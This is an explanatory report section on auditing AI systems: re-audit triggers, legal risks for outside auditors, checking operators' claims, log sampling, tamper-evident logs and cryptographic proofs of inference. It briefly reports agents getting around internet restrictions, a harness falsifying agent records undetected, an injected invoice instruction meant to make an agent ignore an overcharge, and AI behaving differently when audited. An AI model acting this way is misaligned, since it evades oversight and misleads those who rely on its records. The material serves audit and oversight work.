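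Auditors do not yet agree on how large a change to a system must be to require a new audit. A sensible rule would be to repeat the relevant part of the audit whenever a change could make one of its findings false. A new model, further training, a weaker safety filter or a serious incident would usually qualify, but a cosmetic change such as a new button colour would not.

The model can stay the same while its effects change. Suppose the benefits office investigates claimants with a risk score above 80, then lowers the cut-off to 60. The software calculates the same scores, but many more people face an investigation. An audit that found few pointless investigations at the old cut-off would provide little evidence about the new one.

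The tools connected to an AI system also affect how dangerous it is. An agent that at first can only read invoices might pay a fraudulent one if the operator later gives it access to the company's bank account. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on internet access, so the danger depended on those restrictions as well as on the models.

New data can make a finding outdated even if nobody touches the software. If a recession brings many self-employed people to the benefits office, a score that worked well for employees may wrongly flag irregular incomes. The auditor would need current error rates for different groups to notice this.

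The operator usually knows about a planned change first, so it could avoid a new audit by calling the change minor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies flag changes in advance and that auditors check whether the model in use is the one they examined. Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators who work inside the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Such evaluators could learn of changes without waiting for a formal notice, but they would have more time to grow close to the people they assess.

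### Lawsuits against uninvited auditors

An uninvited auditor has no contract that grants access, and a website's terms of service may forbid the auditor's methods. In March 2020 AlgorithmWatch began studying how Instagram chooses which pictures people see. About 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that copied their feeds and sent the data to the researchers. AlgorithmWatch (2021) reported that politicians were likely to reach more people if their posts contained no text. Facebook, which owns Instagram, denied this.

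In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the group's project broke Facebook's ban on automated data collection, and that it would take more formal steps if the group did not resolve the problem. Facebook also said the project violated EU privacy law by collecting pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted those people's data on arrival. It ended the project on 13 July because it could not risk going to court against such a large company.

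Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had not threatened to sue and had repeatedly looked for ways to continue the study without violating users' privacy. The study still ended, which suggests that a company can stop an audit without suing or even intending to sue.

A company can use privacy as a pretext to keep researchers out. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its advertisements, and cited an FTC privacy order. The FTC called that claim "inaccurate". Facebook's concern about privacy did have some basis, because Aleksandr Kogan, who sold users' data to Cambridge Analytica, was also a university researcher.

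A case now before an American appeals court may clarify how far companies can enforce such terms. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had automatically collected public posts to study hate speech on the platform. The Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* explains that X argues the collection broke its terms of service and the research cost it millions of dollars in advertising. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, and X appealed.

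At the hearing on 30 September 2026, the appeal judges appeared sceptical of X's claims, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the damages X wanted for breach of contract, and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information. The court has not yet ruled. Even if the nonprofit wins, it will have spent more than three years in litigation that a small research group might not be able to afford.

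X also relies on a federal anti-hacking law, according to EFF, a digital rights group that supports the nonprofit. In August 2026 the same appeals court read that law narrowly in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI assistant uses Amazon's website on people's behalf. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court thought the person using the assistant, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

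Researchers who supply volunteers with a browser add-on could make a similar argument. But the court limited its preliminary ruling to the facts of that case and said Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. So the researchers might avoid liability under the anti-hacking law while their volunteers could still be sued for breach of contract.

Uninvited auditors may also struggle to use their findings in court. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) examines their legal position, mainly under French law. Unless a law or the operator authorises the audit, the auditor may face legal action even if the findings are correct. A judge may also reject unlawfully obtained evidence, unless breaking the rules was necessary and proportionate.

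These risks depend on how the audit is done. If a travel website claims to list flights by price, an auditor can disprove the claim just by finding an expensive flight listed above a cheaper one. Anyone can repeat that search, so the result is strong evidence, and it involves no personal data. Checking a recruitment website in the same way might require real people's CVs, which privacy law protects. If the auditor instead invents applicants and builds a model of how the website ranks them, the privacy risk falls, but a court may give less weight to conclusions drawn from a model than from the system itself.

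### Safe harbours for good-faith research

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that AI companies' terms of service discourage safety research by exposing researchers to account bans or lawsuits. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a *safe harbour*, a promise or law that protects people from legal action if they follow certain rules. They wanted protection like that which outsiders who test computer security already have.

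*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes protecting researchers from both lawsuits and account bans, since a researcher without an account may be unable to test anything. To keep this protection, researchers would have to follow published rules, report faults responsibly, and not steal or misuse sensitive information. A research team like AlgorithmWatch's could show that it had deleted other people's pictures, but someone who sold the data would lose the protection.

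Companies could offer these terms without waiting for a new law. But AlgorithmWatch pointed out that Facebook could change its terms with 30 days' notice, so researchers might lose a voluntary safe harbour halfway through a study. A safe harbour set by statute would be harder for a company to withdraw. The EU already limits some of these bans, and the European Commission fined X partly for barring eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves.

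A safe harbour lets auditors collect data but does not require the company to answer their questions. With one, AlgorithmWatch could have continued collecting pictures, but Facebook could still have refused to explain why Instagram showed them.

### Standards, cost and qualified people

Even an auditor with full access and legal protection needs a standard for judging the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for the most advanced AI systems. It warns that official standards often take years to update, while AI abilities can change within months. Companies may satisfy an overly rigid standard without becoming safer, or they can exploit an overly loose one by looking for an auditor who interprets it generously.

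One recommendation is to keep audit goals stable and let auditors adapt their methods. Auditors could record their questions, measurements and pass marks before they see any results, which would make it harder to relax the standards afterwards. An oversight body could also give two auditors the same evidence and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also gives cost estimates, which it describes as highly uncertain. An audit at the lowest of its four assurance levels might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

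These sums are small for a frontier developer. A company just above the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold would have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Three yearly audits at $1 million each would add 0.3% to that spending, although they would take 6% of the company's revenue if it had earned only $50 million in that time. Cost is therefore a weak reason for the largest developers to refuse an audit.

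Finding qualified auditors may be harder than paying them. Even METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic used the equivalent of only two and a half full-time staff. Demand for auditors is growing. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of December 2026.

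*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends regular public reports on audit capacity, which would show lawmakers whether there are enough auditors to meet a new requirement. Many specialists own shares in AI companies, which also limits who can audit. Under the proposal, lead auditors could not hold shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs.

Rules that limit an auditor's dependence on one client could also be hard to apply. In other industries, an auditor's independence may be questioned when a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm whose only clients were six frontier developers, each paying the same amount, would get about 17% of its fees from each. It would need other clients, or regulators would have to accept a higher limit.

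*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academics, who already have many of the technical skills, and combining large professional firms with small specialist groups. One lead auditor would remain responsible for the whole report, so that the partners could not blame each other for a missed fault. Training new auditors will take time, and the paper warns that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners. Lawmakers could require audits of the most dangerous systems first and extend the requirement as more people qualify.

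## How an auditor can test whether an answer is true

An auditor with full access and enough time still has to decide which of the operator's answers to believe. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, the auditor first reviews the documents an operator submits and then, as a separate step, checks whether they are truthful, for example by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. Which check is useful depends on what might be wrong with the answer.

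### Four kinds of bad answer

Suppose an auditor asks a benefits office whether its risk score is as accurate for women as for men.

| Kind of answer | What the office replies | What it leaves out or gets wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Our test found no difference | The test found a large difference | A penalty for lying, and the test files |
| Incomplete | Our March test found no difference | A June test found a large one | A duty to volunteer relevant facts |
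| Literally true but misleading | We have upheld no complaint about this | The office does not accept such complaints | A narrower follow-up question |
| Sincere but ignorant | The score is equally accurate for everyone | The manager believes this, but nobody has tested it | Asking how the manager knows, and running a test |

Legal penalties and written representations can discourage most of these. But no penalty can make people tell an auditor something they do not know. The Dutch identity data agency, for example, did not know which variables its passport photo checker used. A penalty for recklessness might stop a manager from guessing, but the auditor would still have no answer.

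The person answering may not know the truth, so the auditor can ask how they know, who else might know, and what the operator did to find out. METR's request for details led Anthropic to discover that its answer about training was wrong. If nobody at the operator has the information, the mandate could require the operator to produce it by a set date, or let the auditor run the test.

### Writing a question that can be checked

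Operators often give assurances that no evidence could disprove, such as "humans oversee our AI". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains how to turn such an assurance into something an auditor can check. The auditor and operator must specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy that the operator claims to follow, including its version
- the actions and period that the claim covers
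- the records that would settle it, who writes them, and whether the auditor can get them
- the rule for deciding whether the claim holds

Zhao imagines a firm whose AI agent summarises files and emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this statement to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Version 3 of the firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends the email. The auditor compares the agent's own log, the approval log on a separate server, and the mail system's delivery log.

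One email in the example went to a press address. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm it in a chat window, but the approval server has no record of a valid approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour has been lost. Zhao calls that case undecidable, because an approval may have existed, and has the auditor report the lost log as a separate failing.

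Agreeing on the rule in advance stops the firm from arguing afterwards that a click in a chat window was good enough. But the rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's public statement, because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents at once. An operator could exploit this by negotiating a claim it knows it can meet, so the audit report should print the original statement beside the version the auditor checked. Zhao constructed the example for teaching and has not tested the method on a real firm.

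### How many records to check

An employer that uses hiring software might say that a person reviews every automated rejection. An auditor could rewrite this as a claim about one version of the software from January to March. The employer's log would have to list every rejection, who reviewed it and when. A single rejection letter sent before anyone reviewed the decision would contradict the claim.

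The auditor may not have time to read the whole log, but can take a random sample. If a share *p* of the rejections had no review, each record the auditor draws has a chance of 1 − *p* of looking fine. The chance that all *n* records look fine is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

chance of finding at least one unreviewed rejection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of rejections without a review | Chance of finding one in 60 records | Chance of finding one in 299 records | Records needed for a 95% chance |
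|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | More than 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 2,995 |

A sample of 60 records is enough to catch a common failure, but would miss one that affects 1% of records more often than not. For a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, the auditor needs about 3 ÷ *p* records, where *p* is the failure rate.

If all 299 records show a review, the auditor can say that the sample would probably have caught an unreviewed rejection if 1% or more had gone without a review. For an employer that rejects 50,000 people, just under 1% could still mean nearly 500 people whom no human considered. The auditor would have to check all the records to confirm that a person reviewed every rejection, although one record without a review would be enough to disprove it.

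The calculation works only if the log is complete and the auditor draws the sample, since an employer could select only records that had been reviewed. The sample must also cover the whole period, because reviewers may have kept up in a quiet week in January and skipped cases in March.

The auditor must also be able to recognise when a logged review did not really happen because, as Zhao notes, a record of approval does not show what the person understood. If an employee clicked "confirm" on 400 rejections in an hour, the log would show 400 reviews. The auditor could ask how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they overturned the software's decisions. If they never overturned one in thousands of cases, the auditor would have good reason to interview them.

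### Who wrote the log

Operators sometimes offer a *tamper-evident log* as proof that their records are reliable. One common design is a *hash chain*, in which software calculates a short code from each entry and the code of the entry before it. If someone later changes an old entry, the codes that follow no longer match. The operator could recalculate the codes to hide the change, so the auditor or another outsider should keep a copy of a recent one.

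A hash chain can reveal changes to an entry after the software wrote it. It cannot show that the entry was true when written, or that the software recorded everything. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a *harness*, the program that runs an AI agent and records what it does. The researchers gave the harness a hash chain and made the harness falsify its records as it worked. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the AI model, and in 14 others it recorded a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

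Records can also be incomplete without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one request from the model at a time. When a model made several in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. For this reason or a similar one, requests were missing from the records of 19 out of 28 runs, but a reader would have found nothing false in those records and no visible gap.

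Careful reading did not reliably reveal tampering when Dai and colleagues tested it. They made one change to each of 115 records and asked people and three AI models whether anyone had tampered with them. Panels of three people caught 37% of the altered records. Two of the AI models caught 49%. The third caught 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the genuine records.

Comparing the records with a separate log worked much better. The researchers kept their own log of everything that passed between the harness and the model. In one test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. The test used short programming tasks in a controlled environment, so the success rate could be lower in a busy company. The need for a separate log is widespread, because none of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a record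 that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

The auditor of the hiring software could compare the number of rejections in the employer's log with the number of rejection letters the employer's email provider delivered. If the provider delivered 12,400 letters and the log lists 12,000 rejections, the auditor should ask about the other 400 before drawing a sample. The auditor could also ask some rejected applicants for their letters and look for those people in the log.

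How reliable the comparison is depends on how independent the keeper of the other record is. In Zhao's example, different teams in the same firm run the agent, the approval server and the mail system. That protects against a careless or dishonest team, but not against senior managers who can give orders to all of them. A record held by another company is safer but can still be false. Wirecard's trustee gave EY papers about money that probably never existed.

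### When the auditor's tools share the operator's faults

Auditors increasingly use AI to read records too long for people, as METR did with GPT-5's written reasoning. If the auditor's tool uses the same model as the system it examines, both may miss the same problem. For example, a supplier might hide an instruction in an invoice to make a company's AI agent ignore an overcharge. The same instruction could fool the auditor's AI when it reads the invoice.

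Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor's tools share with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence without being caught. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Even an audit by a regulator's appointee would get 0 if the auditor used the operator's model to read the operator's own account of events. If either side withholds details of its technology, the grade for shared technology cannot exceed 1, so an operator gains nothing by withholding them.

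Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. If *n* reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of ρ between them, they are worth only this many independent ones:

effective number of reviewers = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between them, even a thousand AI reviewers provide less than two independent opinions. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families counted as roughly two independent judges. Buying models from different companies may therefore not be enough to get independent opinions. Where a question allows it, an auditor can use an ordinary program with fixed rules instead of AI, for example to find rejections with no reviewer's name beside them.

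Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that an internal team using a model from the same family as the audited agent would detect and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. They based this figure on assumed values, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't measure it. They acknowledge that a badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance", even if it has a high grade.

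### What a cryptographic proof can establish

A dishonest company could give its auditor a well-behaved model and serve a different one to the public. Cryptography can detect this without revealing either model. The company first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the model's weights but does not disclose them. With each reply, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced that reply from that prompt. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, whoever checks it learns nothing more about the weights.

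*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a method in which the company's computer converts the model's calculation into a huge set of equations, then must answer a series of random challenges about them. A false calculation would almost certainly fail, and the checker does not have to repeat the whole calculation.

If replies to the auditor and the public both come with proofs tied to the same commitment, the same model produced them. Each proof also covers the input, so it would expose the swapped answers that Goyal and colleagues simulated.

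Two systems published in November 2026 show what provable inference currently requires. Anthropic and academic partners built FlashProve, which *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents as a possible tool for checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its performance. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system and compares the two.

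| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Hides the model's weights | Yes | No |
| Extra cost | 72 to 94 times ordinary use, per graphics processor | 41 to 50 times the computing time |
| Size of one proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
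| What a proof covers | By default, one token | The whole reply |

Sable's proof costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. That is cheap for an audit, but proving every reply would be expensive for a service that answers millions of people. An operator could instead prove only a random sample chosen by the auditor, as long as it committed to all its replies before learning which ones were in the sample. The auditor could use the sampling formula to work out how many proofs it needs.

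FlashProve protects a company's secrets better than Sable does but covers less of each reply. By default, it proves only that one token was the model's most likely choice. Commercial chatbots often pick at random among several likely tokens, and FlashProve does not check that step. Sable checks it, but would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg intends it for models whose weights are already public.

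Both systems also prove the behaviour of a modified model that calculates in whole numbers. Sable's version agreed with the standard Qwen model on the most likely next token in 86.3% of cases. The proof therefore applies to the public service only if that service runs the modified version. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to produce proofs for replies from unmodified commercial software, but one such proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

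Methods that need less computation have other drawbacks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the company commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an earlier system needed 388 seconds to prove one for a model with 7 billion parameters. But the new proof is much larger and includes some of the model's weights. Companies can also use special hardware that certifies which program ran, though the auditor must then trust the chip's maker.

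Proving how a company trained a model is harder still. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. An auditor can avoid needing this proof by asking only whether the finished model achieves a claimed result on inputs the auditor chooses. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the company commits to the weights once, when it releases the model, and can reuse that commitment in later audits.

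No such proof can show that a person reviewed a rejection, that a score is fair, or that the committed model is the only one the operator uses. The proof-checking software can also have faults. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, its computer-checked protocol and its running code all match. An auditor still has to ask which models the operator uses and for what, and check the answer against the operator's bills and records.

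### Why one explanation is not enough

When software turns someone down, the operator may offer a reason. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare an operator who gives a false reason to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them their shoes are wrong. They prove that someone who sees only one decision and one explanation cannot tell whether the explanation is honest.

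If a dishonest operator's model rejects a loan applicant partly because of her age, the operator can build a substitute model that ignores age but also rejects her, then explain the substitute's decision instead. The explanation fits her details and the outcome, and mentions nothing illegal. The operator can always build such a substitute, because it has to agree with the real model about only one person.

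An auditor can expose a false explanation by comparing several decisions. If a bouncer turns someone away and blames their shoes, but admits somebody else in the same shoes, the shoes were not the real reason. For software, the auditor looks for two people who match on everything the operator may lawfully consider but get different results. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an *incoherent pair*. They show that every model that bases decisions on a forbidden characteristic has at least one such pair, and that other models have none. To use this test, the auditor must know every lawful input the model used and make sure that nobody changed the model between the two decisions.

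Finding a pair may take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a set of 1,000 German bank customers. They took some customers' profiles and replaced four sensitive details, including age and whether the person was a foreigner, with those of another customer. The prediction changed in 4.25% of cases on average. When they replaced only the detail that combined sex and marital status, the prediction changed in 0.27% of cases.

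By the formula used for the unreviewed rejections, an auditor would need 69 pairs for a 95% chance of catching the first kind of difference and about 1,100 for the second. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers, 160 and 2,555, for 99% confidence, but by this formula that many pairs would give 99.9%. An auditor who finds no difference still has not proved that the model is honest.

A rejected applicant could hardly run this test alone, and a company could block anyone who sent hundreds of slightly different applications. An auditor with a right to ask can require the company to accept the test cases. The auditor can also ask whether the explanation describes the model that made the decision.

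An AI system may behave differently when someone is auditing it, so the auditor should also look for incoherent pairs among the operator's past decisions about real people. Exact matches will be rarer among these decisions, but the operator made them before it knew which ones the auditor would compare.
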